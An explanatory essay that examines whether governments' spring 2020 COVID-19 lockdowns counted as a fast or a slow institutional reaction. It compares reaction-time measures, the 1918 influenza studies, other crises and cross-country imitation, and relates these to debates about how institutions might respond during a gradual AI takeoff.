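# Whether the spring 2020 lockdowns were a slow or a fast institutional reaction

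## What governments did between December 2019 and April 2020

In early 2020 a new coronavirus spread from Wuhan, China, to almost every country, and governments responded to the disease it causes, COVID-19, with restrictions on daily life that had no modern precedent. Many imposed them within ten to twelve weeks of the first public report. Some people who worry about advanced AI see the response as proof that institutions are too slow for a danger that visibly grows exponentially, while others see proof that institutions can move surprisingly fast.

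### From the first report to the lockdowns

A lockdown is a legally enforced order to stay at home or to close most of public life. Advice to stay at home does not count, nor does a single measure such as closing schools. The table shows how many days after 31 December 2019 each main event happened. For lockdowns, it uses the date of the announcement; most took effect within a day.

| Date | Event | Days since 31 December |
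|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | Wuhan's health commission publishes its first statement on the outbreak | 0 |
| 20 January 2020 | China confirms that the virus passes from person to person | 20 |
| 23 January | Wuhan goes into lockdown | 23 |
| 30 January | WHO declares an international emergency | 30 |
| 9 March | Italy announces a national lockdown | 69 |
| 14 March | Spain | 74 |
| 15 March | Puerto Rico, the first US territory | 75 |
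| 16 March | France | 76 |
| 19 March | California, the first US state | 79 |
| 23 March | United Kingdom | 83 |
| 24 March | India | 84 |

The commission's statement of 31 December listed 27 cases of pneumonia, according to the US Congressional Research Service's chronology *COVID-19 and China* (2020). The World Health Organization's China office picked up the statement the same day, according to *Listings of WHO's response to COVID-19* (2020). Chinese scientists posted the genetic sequence of the virus on 11 January, and Thailand reported the first case outside China on 13 January. On 14 January WHO was still passing on the Chinese authorities' preliminary finding of "no clear evidence" that the disease spread between people, though at a press briefing that day it said limited spread was certainly possible. China confirmed such spread on 20 January. On 23 January Wuhan, a city of about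 11 million people, suspended public transport and barred residents from leaving, in a lockdown that lasted until 8 April.

WHO's emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January and split evenly over whether to recommend declaring a "public health emergency of international concern", then the organisation's highest formal alarm. Several members thought they had too little information for a decision that allowed no intermediate level of warning. The committee met again on 30 January and advised a declaration, which WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, made the same day. By then, 18 countries outside China had a total of 98 known cases and no deaths.

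Italy locked down nearly six weeks after that declaration. Some governments restricted entry sooner. On 31 January President Trump suspended entry to the United States for most foreigners who had been in mainland China in the previous two weeks. On 4 February Tedros told WHO's executive board that the world had "a window of opportunity", with only 176 cases outside China. On 24 February the leaders of a joint mission of WHO and Chinese experts, back from Wuhan and other places, warned that much of the world was "not yet ready, in mindset and materially" for the measures China had used.

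Italy reached its national lockdown in stages. It passed an emergency decree-law on 23 February and put Lombardy, the region around Milan, under restrictions before the rest of the country. On the evening of 9 March, the prime minister, Giuseppe Conte, extended the restrictions to all of Italy from the next morning, telling Italians that "unfortunately we have no time", as VareseNews reported in *Coronavirus, tutta Italia zona protetta* (2020). The review *Effectiveness of social distancing measures and lockdowns for reducing transmission of COVID-19* counts Italy as the first European country to impose stay-at-home orders. WHO called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March. The United Kingdom locked down on 23 March, two weeks after Conte's announcement, and its public inquiry later judged that this was too late.

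In the United States, states and territories had the power to issue stay-at-home orders, so the country had no single lockdown date. In *Timing of State and Territorial COVID-19 Stay-at-Home Orders*, Moreland, Herlihy and colleagues classified orders as mandatory if they used "shall" or "must" and as advisory if they used "should". By the end of May, 42 states and territories had issued mandatory orders, which covered 73 percent of US counties. Eight others only advised people to stay home, and six did neither.

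### How much of the world closed

The news agency AFP's count of people whom governments had told to stay at home reached 500 million on 18 March, one billion on 23 March, two billion on 24 March and three billion on 25 March (Medical Xpress, *Coronavirus*, 2020). India's order, which covered around 1.3 billion people, accounts for much of the rise on 25 March. By 17 April the count was 4.5 billion, or 58 percent of the world's population.

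These totals mix orders with advice. AFP's tally for 2 April, which VOA published as *Half of Humanity in Virus Confinement*, breaks down as follows:

- 2.78 billion people, in 49 countries and territories, had to stay at home by law.
- About 600 million lived where the government urged people to stay in but threatened no fines or arrests, as in Germany, Canada and Mexico.
- About 500 million lived under evening and night curfews.
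- More than 30 million lived in cities that nobody could enter or leave.

About 36 percent of the world's population was under a lockdown in the strict sense, compared with the half reported in the headline. Later growth in the total also came mostly from softer measures. AFP's count rose by some 600 million people between 2 and 17 April, but only about 150 million of them were newly under compulsory orders. In most places with a lockdown, people could still go out to buy food, see a doctor or get to work.

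School closures reached further than compulsory confinement. On 23 March, 1.3 billion learners were unable to attend school or university, according to a figure from UNESCO, the UN's education agency, reported in the World Economic Forum's *COVID-19's staggering impact on global education* (2020). On 3 April, the World Bank's *Education Systems' Response to COVID19* (2020) listed 158 countries with schools closed and another 14 with schools partly closed, more than three times the number in which AFP had found compulsory confinement a day earlier. UNESCO figures in Brookings' *School closures, government responses, and learning inequality around the world during COVID-19* show that nationwide closures affected more than 91 percent of all enrolled learners by 14 April.

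The standard source for comparing countries is the Oxford COVID-19 Government Response Tracker, which Hale, Angrist and colleagues describe in *A Global Panel Database of Pandemic Policies (Oxford COVID-19 Government Response Tracker)*. About 400 volunteers used government announcements and news reports to code the policies in force in 19 areas, for each day from 1 January 2020 and for more than 180 countries. Eight areas concern closure and containment: schools, workplaces, public events, gatherings, public transport, staying at home, movement within the country and international travel. The others cover economic support and health policies such as testing and contact tracing.

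Most areas have a scale of a few steps. For staying at home it runs from 0 (no measure) through 1 (a recommendation) to 2 and 3 (requirements of increasing strictness). A separate mark records whether a policy applied to the whole country or only to part of it. The tracker then converts each entry to a score from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × (v − 0.5 × (F − f)) / N

Here v is the step on the scale and N is the highest step. F is 1 if the policy area has a geographic mark, and f is 1 if the policy covered the whole country and 0 if it did not. A nationwide order at step 2 of 3 scores 67, and the same order confined to one region scores 50. The "stringency index", which most commentary uses, is the simple average of nine such scores for the eight closure areas and public information campaigns.

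This coding affects any estimate of speed based on the tracker. It dates a policy from the day it came into force, and it records a region's rules as the national ones if they were stricter. It also doesn't measure enforcement or compliance. France and the United Kingdom got the same score for their stay-at-home orders, although France, unlike the United Kingdom, required people to fill in a form each time they left the house.

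Even so, governments clearly tightened restrictions sharply in March 2020. Using the same data, Phillips, Zhang and Petherick (2021) found in *A year of living distantly* that 90 percent of countries scored between 0 and 25 on the stringency index at the start of the month, and 90 percent scored between 45 and 95 at the end. Hale and colleagues found that most governments made this change within the same two weeks in mid-March, whatever the state of their own epidemics. Most did so before their tenth death from COVID-19, and many before their tenth recorded case. The researchers suggest that governments may have been watching their neighbours, or the world as a whole, and moving together.

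Countries tended to impose stay-at-home orders after information campaigns, travel controls and school closures. By mid-April, almost 70 percent of countries had a compulsory order or a curfew in force. This share is larger than AFP's tallies imply, at least partly because Phillips and colleagues count a country if any part of it was under such an order. The measures they count range from a militarised lockdown in Rwanda to a night-time curfew in Zimbabwe.

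### Exponential growth, doubling time and R

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor over equal periods of time. Its doubling time is how long it takes to double. An epidemic grows this way in its early phase because each infected person can infect others. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people each infected person infects. The epidemic grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when R is below 1.

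If a town has 100 newly infected people and each infects two others about five days later, R is 2 and new infections double every five days. The town would have 200 new infections after five days, 400 after ten, and 6,400 after thirty. A lockdown on day thirty that cut R from 2 to 1 would hold new infections at 6,400 every five days, whereas the same lockdown on the first day would have held them at 100. New infections fall only if R drops below 1.

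Stay-at-home orders could realistically halve R. In the review of distancing measures, most of the studies that reported a relative reduction in R estimated that the orders cut it by around 50 percent, though the estimates ranged from 6 to 81 percent and the studies defined the orders differently.

The world's reported cases followed the same arithmetic that spring. According to Phillips and colleagues, new cases went from 5,700 a week in late February to 479,000 a week at the start of April, a factor of about 2.4 every week. The doubling time follows from the weekly factor:

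doubling time = 7 days × ln 2 / ln 2.4 ≈ 5.5 days

For the next five weeks the count stayed between 500,000 and 600,000 a week, which is roughly what an R of 1 would produce. These are counts of positive tests, and testing capacity varied widely between countries, so the true doubling time may have been somewhat different.

### Gradual takeoff

In discussions of AI risk, "takeoff" means the transition from modestly capable AI to AI far more capable than people. A sudden takeoff happens so quickly that the outside world hardly notices before it is over, while in a gradual (or "slow") takeoff, less powerful AI visibly changes the world for years first. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts massive economic and technological change during those years, before AI surpasses humans.

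Under the usual test, from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, takeoff is slow if world output completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling. World output now grows by around 3 percent a year, so it doubles in a little over twenty years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year. Even a "slow" takeoff therefore means an economy growing several times faster than today's, and it is slow only compared with a fast takeoff.

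If AI takeoff is sudden, governments have little chance to respond, and the outcome depends mainly on what developers did beforehand. A gradual takeoff gives institutions time, but its value depends on how they behave when a threat is visible and growing and has not yet done most of its damage. In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*, Victoria Krakovna (2020) writes that a gradual takeoff should let institutions learn from experience with weaker systems, act on warning signs, and agree in good time that there is a serious problem. Krakovna argues that the pandemic offered all three opportunities and that most of the world's institutions wasted them. One critic of the analogy agrees that the response was poor but argues that most institutions acted within about two months, which was probably too slow for the virus but would be more than fast enough in a takeoff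 that leaves years for the relevant decisions.

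## When the clock starts and when it stops

A reaction time runs from a signal of danger to an action, so anyone who quotes one has to name both. Italy's national lockdown came 69 days, or roughly ten weeks, after Wuhan's first public statement. Other choices of signal and action give different figures that fit the same events equally well.

Italy's reaction time can be anything from 23 to 89 days, depending on the start and end dates used. The shorter figure runs from the country's first reported case, on 31 January (Imai, Gaythorpe and colleagues, 2020, *Adoption and impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions for COVID-19*), to the government's emergency decree-law. The longer figure runs from Wuhan's statement to 29 March, when the Italian epidemic appeared to be slowing down (Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues, 2021, *Challenges in control of COVID-19*).

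### Choosing a start

The clock could start with the first report, on 31 December, which is the same date for every country. But few people would expect a government to close a country over 27 cases of pneumonia. The confirmation on 20 January that the virus passed from person to person is a better candidate, since without such spread there is no epidemic to stop. WHO's declaration of 30 January was formal and addressed to every government, but it was itself a delayed institutional reaction, so starting the clock there leaves out some of the slowness in dispute.

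A local start counts from when the danger reached the government's own territory. The first local case is the obvious marker, but its date depends on how hard the country was looking for cases. Starting there also leaves out any warning the government had earlier. Singapore introduced some distancing measures before its first case, as Imai and colleagues note, so its reaction time would be negative.

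The first local death is harder to miss but comes late. *Inferring UK COVID‐19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data* (Wood, 2021) brings together studies in which symptoms typically appeared about five days after infection, and patients who died did so on average 18 to 20 days after symptoms began. A first death therefore points to an infection more than three weeks old. Some researchers wait for a set number of deaths, such as ten, which starts the clock even later but makes countries easier to compare because a single traveller's death cannot start it.

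Any worldwide start leaves the ranking of countries unchanged, because it takes the same number of days off everyone's total. Local starts can reverse it:

| Country | Lockdown | Days from first report (31 December) | Days from 500th known local case (estimate) | Position relative to first local death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 9 March | 69 | 12 | After 366 deaths |
| Israel | 19 March | 79 | 1 | Before any death |
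| India | 24 March | 84 | −1 | Few or no deaths |
| South Africa | 27 March | 87 | 3 | Before any death |

The case and death counts come from Pellis and colleagues, except for Israel's, which come from Loewenthal, Abadi and colleagues (2020), in *COVID‐19 pandemic‐related lockdown*. The estimates in the fourth column assume that known cases doubled every three days, the average that Pellis and colleagues found for European epidemics before restrictions:

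days since 500th case = 3 × log₂(known cases at lockdown / 500)

Italy had 7,375 known cases, nearly four doublings above 500, or about 12 days at the European doubling time. India had 434 and had not yet reached 500. That doubling time may not apply to India or South Africa, and all four countries missed many infections. A difference of a day or two therefore means little, but Italy's move from first place to last reflects a much larger difference.

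The United Kingdom's position also depends on the measure used. Loewenthal and colleagues calculated a "response time" for 37 mostly rich countries, from the day of the tenth death to the day people began to move around less, as measured by requests to Apple's map service. Movement began to fall after the tenth death only in France, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. The United Kingdom therefore counts as early, although its own public inquiry judged that it locked down too late.

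### Choosing a stop

That result also depends on when the clock stops, since Loewenthal and colleagues stopped it at a change in behaviour, whereas most comparisons stop it at a law. The earliest possible stop is the first measure of any kind, which in the places Imai and colleagues examined was usually travel advice or a travel restriction. A government can issue travel advice very easily, and if that is enough to stop the clock, nearly every government was fast.

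Official advice to the whole population is a more serious step, and it can work. The British government told people with symptoms to isolate from 13 March. It introduced wider advisory restrictions on 16 March, according to Radio Royal's *All four UK governments failed to appreciate scale of COVID pandemic threat*, and imposed the lockdown a week later. *Analysis of temporal trends in potential COVID-19 cases reported through NHS Pathways* found that reports of possible COVID-19 through England's health helplines and website were already falling from 18 March. In Sweden, which never had a lockdown, Loewenthal and colleagues found that movement dropped by 29 percent.

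A legal lockdown is easy to date, and it is so disruptive that no government orders one for show. But if only a lockdown stops the clock, a government that acts early enough to avoid one has no reaction time. The British inquiry's report, as quoted in The Doctor, the British Medical Association's magazine, found that earlier restrictions might have made the lockdown of 23 March shorter or unnecessary. *Containing COVID-19* avoids relying on a lockdown date by comparing how strict each country's measures were seven days after its first case.

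The most important end point for health is the day infections begin to fall. Researchers can't observe that day directly, so they estimate it weeks later, and they disagree. Wood worked backwards from daily deaths and inferred that fatal infections in the United Kingdom were already declining before the lockdown. Flaxman and colleagues had earlier found that R fell below 1 only after the lockdown. Wood traced the difference to their model's assumption that R could change only in steps on the dates of government measures. When Wood relaxed that assumption, the same model also placed the decline before the lockdown.

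Wood's method also has a bias. In a simulated epidemic that only the lockdown stopped, it placed the peak of infections two or three days before the lockdown, although the true peak was one day before it. Wood also accepts that the lockdown may have pushed R down further. So the disagreement is about a few days, but whether the law or the earlier advice counts as the effective reaction depends on it.

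### Four parts of the delay

Between the first infections and a visible fall in cases, four different things take time:

- Detection runs from infection to a recorded case. Symptoms took about five days to appear. Getting from symptoms to hospital took another 5.1 days on average in the United Kingdom, 4.4 in Hong Kong and 2.6 in Singapore. Pellis and colleagues found that the two stages together never took less than nine days, except in Singapore.
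- Decision runs from the evidence to the order. In Europe the average time from the first death to lockdown was 9.0 days, according to Dye, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *The scale and dynamics of COVID-19 epidemics across Europe*. Counted from WHO's declaration, Italy took 39 days.
- Implementation runs from the order to a change in what people do. Behaviour could change more slowly than the law. In Italy, where restrictions came in stages, movement took 20 days to fall from its normal level to its lowest.
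- Visible effect runs from the change in behaviour to a change in the data. Pellis and colleagues found that measures typically took at least nine days to show in case counts, during which cases could grow eightfold. In Hubei, the province around Wuhan, new cases peaked about two weeks after the lockdown. In England daily deaths rose until about 10 April, 18 days after it.

The delay before a government detects an outbreak and the delay before its lockdown shows an effect are largely the same biological lag. If the government relies on hospital cases both to detect the outbreak and to judge the lockdown, these delays total at least 18 days, even if it decides instantly and everyone obeys at once. Better testing can shorten them. The time taken to decide depends more on the institution itself than the other delays do, and it is what people usually mean when they call a government slow. A figure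 such as "ten weeks from the first report" combines all these delays with the time the virus took to arrive.

### An explicit clock from 1918

Public health researchers had defined reaction times long before COVID-19. The best-known example is *Nonpharmaceutical Interventions Implemented by US Cities During the 1918-1919 Influenza Pandemic*, published in 2007 by Markel, Lipman and colleagues. It covers 43 large American cities over 24 weeks from September 1918. The researchers took weekly deaths from census reports, and dated each city's measures from health department records and at least two daily newspapers per city.

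The study's "public health response time" starts on the day a city's weekly excess death rate from pneumonia and influenza first passed twice the normal rate. It stops at the first legally enforced measure of three kinds: closing schools, banning public gatherings, or isolating the sick and quarantining their contacts. The study uses deaths for the start because nobody could tell exactly when the virus had reached a city. Response times ranged from 11 days before the threshold, in New York, to 35 days after it, in St Paul. Only four cities acted before reaching the threshold.

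Cities that acted earlier tended to have fewer deaths. The median toll was 451 excess deaths per 100,000 people in the faster half and 580 in the slower half. Across all 43 cities, the rank correlation between response time and total deaths was 0.37, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation between response time and the time to the first peak in deaths was much stronger, at −0.74, but part of it arises because Markel and colleagues counted the time to the peak from the first measure. An earlier measure therefore lengthens that interval even if it has no effect on the epidemic.

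There were large exceptions. Grand Rapids took 17 days to act and had the lowest death rate, while Pittsburgh took the median seven days and had the highest. Markel also told CIDRAP, an infectious disease research centre, that it was impossible to tell how fully cities had enforced their measures.

Markel and colleagues also list each city's first recorded case, so the same measures can be timed from other starting points. In the first column of figures below, the starting point is 27 August, the date of the earliest case recorded in any of the 43 cities.

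| City | Days from 27 August | Days from first local case | Days from death threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 22 | 13 | −11 |
| Boston | 29 | 21 | 13 |
| Philadelphia | 37 | 37 | 8 |
| Pittsburgh | 38 | 30 | 7 |
| St Louis | 42 | 15 | 1 |

St Louis was the slowest of the five cities by calendar date, but the second fastest counting from either its first case or the death threshold. Boston was 16 days faster than Philadelphia counting from the first case, but five days slower counting from the death threshold. Neither local starting point is unusual. Infection Control Today's *Rapid Response was Crucial to Containing the 1918 Flu Pandemic* (2007) reported on two other studies of 1918 that compared cities by how soon they acted after their first cases.

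When the clock stops can also be contentious. In *Comments on the nonpharmaceutical interventions in New York City and Chicago*, the historian John Barry (2007) disputed the dates for those two cities, which were among the four that had acted before the threshold. He found no trace of a quarantine in New York's health department records, which were detailed enough to include the number of laboratory flasks washed. The evidence for a quarantine came from the city health commissioner's statements in newspapers. New York also kept its schools open and did not ban public gatherings. If Barry is right, New York, the fastest city in the study, never took any of the three measures and so has no response time.

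Barry found that Chicago's only actions on the date in question were a ban on public funerals and an order for teachers to inspect pupils. The city closed its theatres and dance halls three weeks later. Markel and colleagues defended their account of New York with press reports from the time. Barry had checked only these two cities and did not think the errors disproved the link between early action and fewer deaths.

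### The 7-1-7 target

In *7-1-7*, Frieden, Lee and colleagues (2021) responded to COVID-19 and other recent epidemics by proposing a newer standard with a separate deadline for each stage of the delay. Under this standard, a country should detect an outbreak within seven days of its emergence, notify the responsible health authority within one day of detection, and complete its early response within seven days of notification.

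Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*, set out the exact definitions. For a disease new to an area, emergence is the day the first patient developed symptoms. Detection is the day anyone first recorded the event in any system. The early response is complete when officials have taken seven actions:

- begun an investigation
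- made a first assessment of the risk
- confirmed the cause in a laboratory
- started proper treatment and infection control in health facilities
- started countermeasures in the affected communities
- started informing the public
- set up a body to coordinate the work

The list does not include lockdowns, so a country could meet the full target without ordering one. It could also order one promptly after missing all three deadlines.

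Bochner and colleagues applied the target to 41 outbreaks and other health emergencies between 2018 and 2022 in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. Countries met the detection deadline in 54 percent of these events, the notification deadline in 71 percent, the response deadline in 49 percent and all three in 27 percent. They met the full target in three of the six outbreaks of COVID-19 or influenza A. The rates are not representative, because officials picked events that had usable records and reflected their country's main risks.

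Thailand did better, and its count was much more complete. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* covers all 1,435 events that met the national criteria between January 2024 and June 2025, and half of them met the full target. Results at the response stage can be much worse elsewhere. In the 7-1-7 Alliance's *7-1-7 data insights*, which has figures from several countries, 39 percent of outbreaks of vaccine-preventable diseases met the response deadline, compared with 60 percent of other outbreaks.

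McClelland (2026), one of the target's original proposers, reports that her organisation, Resolve to Save Lives, has supported its use in nearly 90 countries, with Europe notably absent. So there is still little evidence on how the European governments at the centre of the argument about 2020 would score.

### Whose reaction

The 7-1-7 reviews also record where in the health system each delay arose. In the five countries that Bochner and colleagues studied, 61 percent of the obstacles to detection were in clinics, hospitals and communities. Obstacles to notification and response arose most often in district, city or provincial administrations. In a national total, all of these delays would count as the country's, even if the ministry in the capital acted within hours of being notified.

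The British inquiry faced a similar problem, since the United Kingdom has four governments. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) reports that the inquiry criticised all four and found that those of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had relied too much on the UK government to lead. A single reaction time for the whole country would not show that reliance.

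The world's governments made no joint decision to lock down, so measuring their collective reaction time means choosing a threshold at which to stop the clock. Counting from the first report, the reaction took 23 days if the clock stops at Wuhan's lockdown, and 93 days if it stops on 2 April, when more than a third of humanity was under lockdown by AFP's count.

Starting the clock when the virus reached each place can also be misleading if governments copied one another, as many may have done in mid-March. Two governments that acted on the same day can then have very different reaction times only because the virus reached one of them weeks earlier.

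Calling the reaction "fast" or "slow" therefore requires specifying whose reaction is being timed and when the clock starts and stops. For example, anyone can check the claim that "Italy's government took 39 days from WHO's declaration to order a national lockdown" or compare it with another government's record. The claim that "Institutions took ten weeks" doesn't specify which institutions, or which events start and stop the clock.

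## Speed compared with how institutions usually act

Italy took 39 days from WHO's declaration to lock down, but calling that fast or slow takes a benchmark, a standard to judge it against. People who call the reaction fast usually take theirs from the way institutions normally behave. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Institutions normally take months or years over costly action.
2. In early 2020 governments took extremely costly action within weeks.
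3. So institutions can move far faster than their usual record suggests.

The second premise is reasonably well supported, since most of the lockdowns came within twelve weeks, even counting from Wuhan's first statement. The first premise needs more care because "institutions" and "action" each cover very different things.

### Other crises

The table compares two lockdowns with other costly public decisions. Each interval runs from a prominent warning until the authorities issued the order, enacted the law or signed the treaty.

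| Action | Alarm | Time taken | Kind of action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding of civilian flights in the US, 2001 | First plane hits the World Trade Center | About an hour | Order |
| US bank rescue law, 2008 | Lehman Brothers collapses | 18 days | New statute |
| Italy's lockdown, 2020 | WHO's declaration | 39 days | Order under a new decree-law |
| Patriot Act, 2001 | Attacks of 11 September | 45 days | New statute |
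| UK lockdown, 2020 | WHO's declaration | 53 days | Order |
| US antiterrorism law, 1996 | Oklahoma City bombing | About a year | New statute |
| US financial reform law, 2010 | Lehman Brothers collapses | 22 months | New statute |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Chemists link CFCs to ozone loss, 1974 | 13 years | Treaty |

The $700 billion bank rescue shows how quickly even a divided legislature can act. According to the television station ABC30, the final vote came little more than two weeks after the US treasury secretary, Henry Paulson, and the head of the central bank, Ben Bernanke, concluded that a massive intervention was essential. PBS (2008) reported that the House of Representatives first defeated a version of the bill by 228 votes to 205, and that the Senate passed a new one two days later. The House then accepted the new version, four days after voting down the first.

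The United States changed its security laws almost as quickly after 11 September 2001. The Senate passed two major bills within a month, according to PBS (2001). The president signed the Patriot Act, which widened surveillance powers, on 26 October (History.com, *George W. Bush signs the Patriot Act* (2009)). In the Senate's final debate, one speaker pointed out that Congress had finished months sooner than it did after the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995 (Congressional Record, 2001).

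So the first premise is too broad. Congress needs years for some laws and weeks for others, and a large shock seems to account for much of the difference. In response to the collapse of Lehman Brothers, Congress passed a rescue in 18 days and a reform of the financial system in 22 months.

These figures depend on which event counts as the alarm, as do the reaction times for COVID-19. American mortgage lending had been in visible trouble for more than a year when Lehman failed. Counted from August 2007, when money markets first seized up, the rescue law took about 14 months. The ozone treaty looks faster if the count starts later, in May 1985, when British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol 28 months after that report.

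The first local death is a closer match to a bank failure or a terrorist attack than WHO's declaration, which came before most countries had seen any harm at home. European governments locked down an average of nine days after that death, less time than it took to pass either of the emergency statutes.

In the 1918 influenza pandemic, the typical large American city acted about a week after reaching Markel and colleagues' death threshold, so rapid closures were not new in 2020. But no country locked down during the influenza pandemics of 1957 and 1968, though each killed around a million people or more. The 2020 closures were unprecedented in their extent and in how many places they happened at once.

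### Orders, statutes and treaties

An order under existing powers needs a decision by one government, or even one minister. A statute needs a majority in a legislature, and a treaty needs agreement between countries with different interests. The ozone treaty is therefore a poor benchmark for lockdowns unless they required a similar agreement.

Governments mostly did not wait for new laws before imposing lockdowns. In *States of Emergencies*, the legal scholars Versteeg and Ginsburg (2020) found three broad legal bases for the measures: a state of emergency under the constitution, existing laws on public health or disasters, and new emergency legislation. England's lockdown regulations were based on a 1984 public health act, and India's order on a 2005 disaster management act. France confined its population by decree a week before its parliament passed a law creating a "state of health emergency".

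Governments were also used to declaring emergencies. *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* counts at least 125 national governments that declared one over COVID-19. Between 1985 and 2014, at least 137 countries had declared an emergency at least once. Most countries had already done the slow part of the work before the virus appeared, which was agreeing on who may suspend which rights and for how long.

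Ginsburg and Versteeg (2020) surveyed more than 100 countries in *The Bound Executive* and found that courts, legislatures and regional governments all constrained national leaders, so a lack of checks does not explain why leaders moved fast. Courts insisted on proper procedure and weighed restrictions against public health, and many legislatures passed new laws. They argue that a government depends more on others in a pandemic than in a security crisis, because a pandemic unfolds more slowly, information is scattered, and local authorities have to carry out the response.

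This narrows the argument for "fast". The lockdowns are good evidence that governments will use powers they already hold, at enormous cost, within weeks. They are much weaker evidence about how quickly governments can create new powers or reach international agreements. The statutes of 2001 and 2008 are better evidence about new powers, and both were passed after a disaster.

### How closely governments moved together

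Countries' lockdown decisions in March 2020 depended on one another, so they are not dozens of separate examples of institutions acting quickly. Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries*, studied the 36 countries that then belonged to the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. About 80 percent of them adopted the same four measures within two weeks in March, although their health systems, populations and outbreaks differed widely.

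To find out why, the researchers took policy dates from the Oxford tracker and modelled how long each country took, from its first known case, to adopt each of several nationwide measures. These included closing schools and workplaces, cancelling public events and restricting movement within the country, so the study covers more than lockdowns. The model estimates a "hazard", which is roughly the chance that a country adopts a measure on a given day if it has not yet done so:

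hazard = baseline × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

Each x is a characteristic of the country, such as its death rate or the number of its neighbours that have already acted. Each β sets how strongly that characteristic affects the hazard, and exp(β) is the "hazard ratio", the factor by which the hazard is multiplied when x rises by one.

For each country in its region that had already closed schools, a country was 1.32 times as likely to close its own on any given day (hazard ratio 1.32, 95 percent confidence interval 1.13 to 1.54). Three more such neighbours would make it about 2.3 times as likely (1.32³ ≈ 2.3). A country's own death rate predicted its timing poorly. Densely populated countries acted sooner, and countries with more hospital beds acted later.

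Stronger democracies were somewhat slower to act. The hazard ratio was 0.94 for each point on a 100-point democracy scale, so ten extra points would cut the hazard almost in half. But the finding is fragile, because the confidence interval reached 0.999, just below 1, which would mean no effect. Stronger democracies also responded more to what their neighbours did.

Some of what looks like imitation between neighbouring countries may be a shared response to the same threat, since neighbours watch the same news and the virus often reaches them at about the same time. Sebhatu and colleagues controlled for recorded deaths and got the same results with recorded cases, but neither figure measures infections as they happen. Their main results held when they allowed for a general effect of WHO's pandemic announcement on 11 March.

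A government adviser's account also suggests that Britain imitated other countries' lockdowns. UnHerd (2020) quotes an interview in The Times in which the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson recalled that when his fellow advisers saw China's lockdown, they assumed "we couldn't get away with it in Europe". After Italy locked down, he said, "we realised we could."

If that is right, the reaction had a slow stage and a fast one. Italy locked down 46 days after Wuhan. Spain followed five days after Italy, France after seven and the United Kingdom after fourteen. Until one democracy had shown that a lockdown was possible, each had a reason to think it impossible. After that, others could copy it very quickly, so the speed of the whole group depended heavily on when the first one acted.

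Sebhatu and colleagues point out that a country that copies its neighbours may lock down too early or too late for its own epidemic, and their data can't show which. Most rich countries did the same thing within a fortnight, which suggests that they reacted quickly, but not necessarily at the right time.

### Speed relative to forecasts

A reaction can also be fast compared with what people expected. In June 2020 a post on LessWrong, an online forum whose members had long discussed risks from AI, argued that many of them had underestimated how strongly the world would react. The post, *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks*, uses "X-risks" for existential risks, dangers that could destroy humanity or its future. Its evidence is a collection of predictions and admissions of surprise:

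- On 1 March Wei Dai, a regular contributor to the forum, predicted that half the world would catch the virus and that 190 to 760 million people would die.
- On 19 March the economist Robin Hanson warned against high hopes for governments that copied only "a few surface features" of China's policy. Two months later New Zealand and Germany had suppressed their first waves by doing roughly that.
- Government modellers had predicted that London would run out of intensive care capacity, and it did not.
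- Tara Kirk Sell, a health security researcher, said she had not had much faith that stay-at-home orders were possible in the United States.
- British behavioural scientists had, according to the post, been almost certain that people would not obey a strict lockdown well enough. Compliance turned out higher than expected.

Some of these failures are better evidence than others. Half the world is about 3.9 billion people, so Dai's forecast implied that between 5 and 20 percent of those infected would die. According to the post, early estimates of how many patients needed hospital care were much too high, and the death rate with overwhelmed hospitals was around 2 percent. At that rate, the same number of infections would have killed about 78 million people. Most of the error in Dai's forecast therefore came from overestimating how deadly the disease was, and only the rest can have come from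 underestimating the reaction. More than half the world probably did catch the virus eventually, many of them after vaccination.

The predictions about policy are stronger evidence, since a mistake about hospital care cannot explain them. But the post doesn't use a representative sample. According to the post, superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and the forecasting site Metaculus had consistently expected fewer than 10 million deaths, so some forecasters had evidently allowed for a strong reaction.

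The claim about British behavioural scientists is the most doubtful. A witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) attributes the government's initial delay to fears of "behavioural fatigue", the idea that people would tire of restrictions. This differs from expecting people to disobey at the start, and the scientists may not have been the source of the idea. The journalist Vincent Wood (2020), in *Government delayed lockdown over fears of ‘behavioural fatigue’*, reported that Robert West, a member of the government's behavioural science advisory group, said no such thing exists in behavioural science. The inquiry's chair, Heather Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, cited fatigue as an example of advice that had lacked accountability. It is therefore unclear who in government underestimated the public.

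### The "Morituri Nolumus Mori" effect

The LessWrong post attributes the failed forecasts to a consistent short-term aversion to danger among governments and individuals, which is stronger than many people had suspected and fades when the threat is no longer imminent. It calls this the "Morituri Nolumus Mori" effect, after a line in a Terry Pratchett novel that means "we who are about to die don't want to".

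The post's main evidence is the behaviour of R. Without any response, R would have been 3 or 4, yet in countries with little coordination, such as the United States, it settled close to 1. The post attributes this to a control system, similar to a thermostat. When cases rise, people stay at home and officials tighten the rules, which lowers R. When cases fall, people and officials relax, and R rises again. These two tendencies balance when R is near 1. A later comment on the post reported that R in the United States was oscillating around 1 and had reached it for the third time.

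On this account, planning adds to the automatic reaction. European lockdowns brought R down to between 0.6 and 0.8, and the Wuhan lockdown brought it down to 0.4, whereas fear alone might only have held it near 1. People were already moving around much less before lockdowns began, and they also moved around much less in places that never had one.

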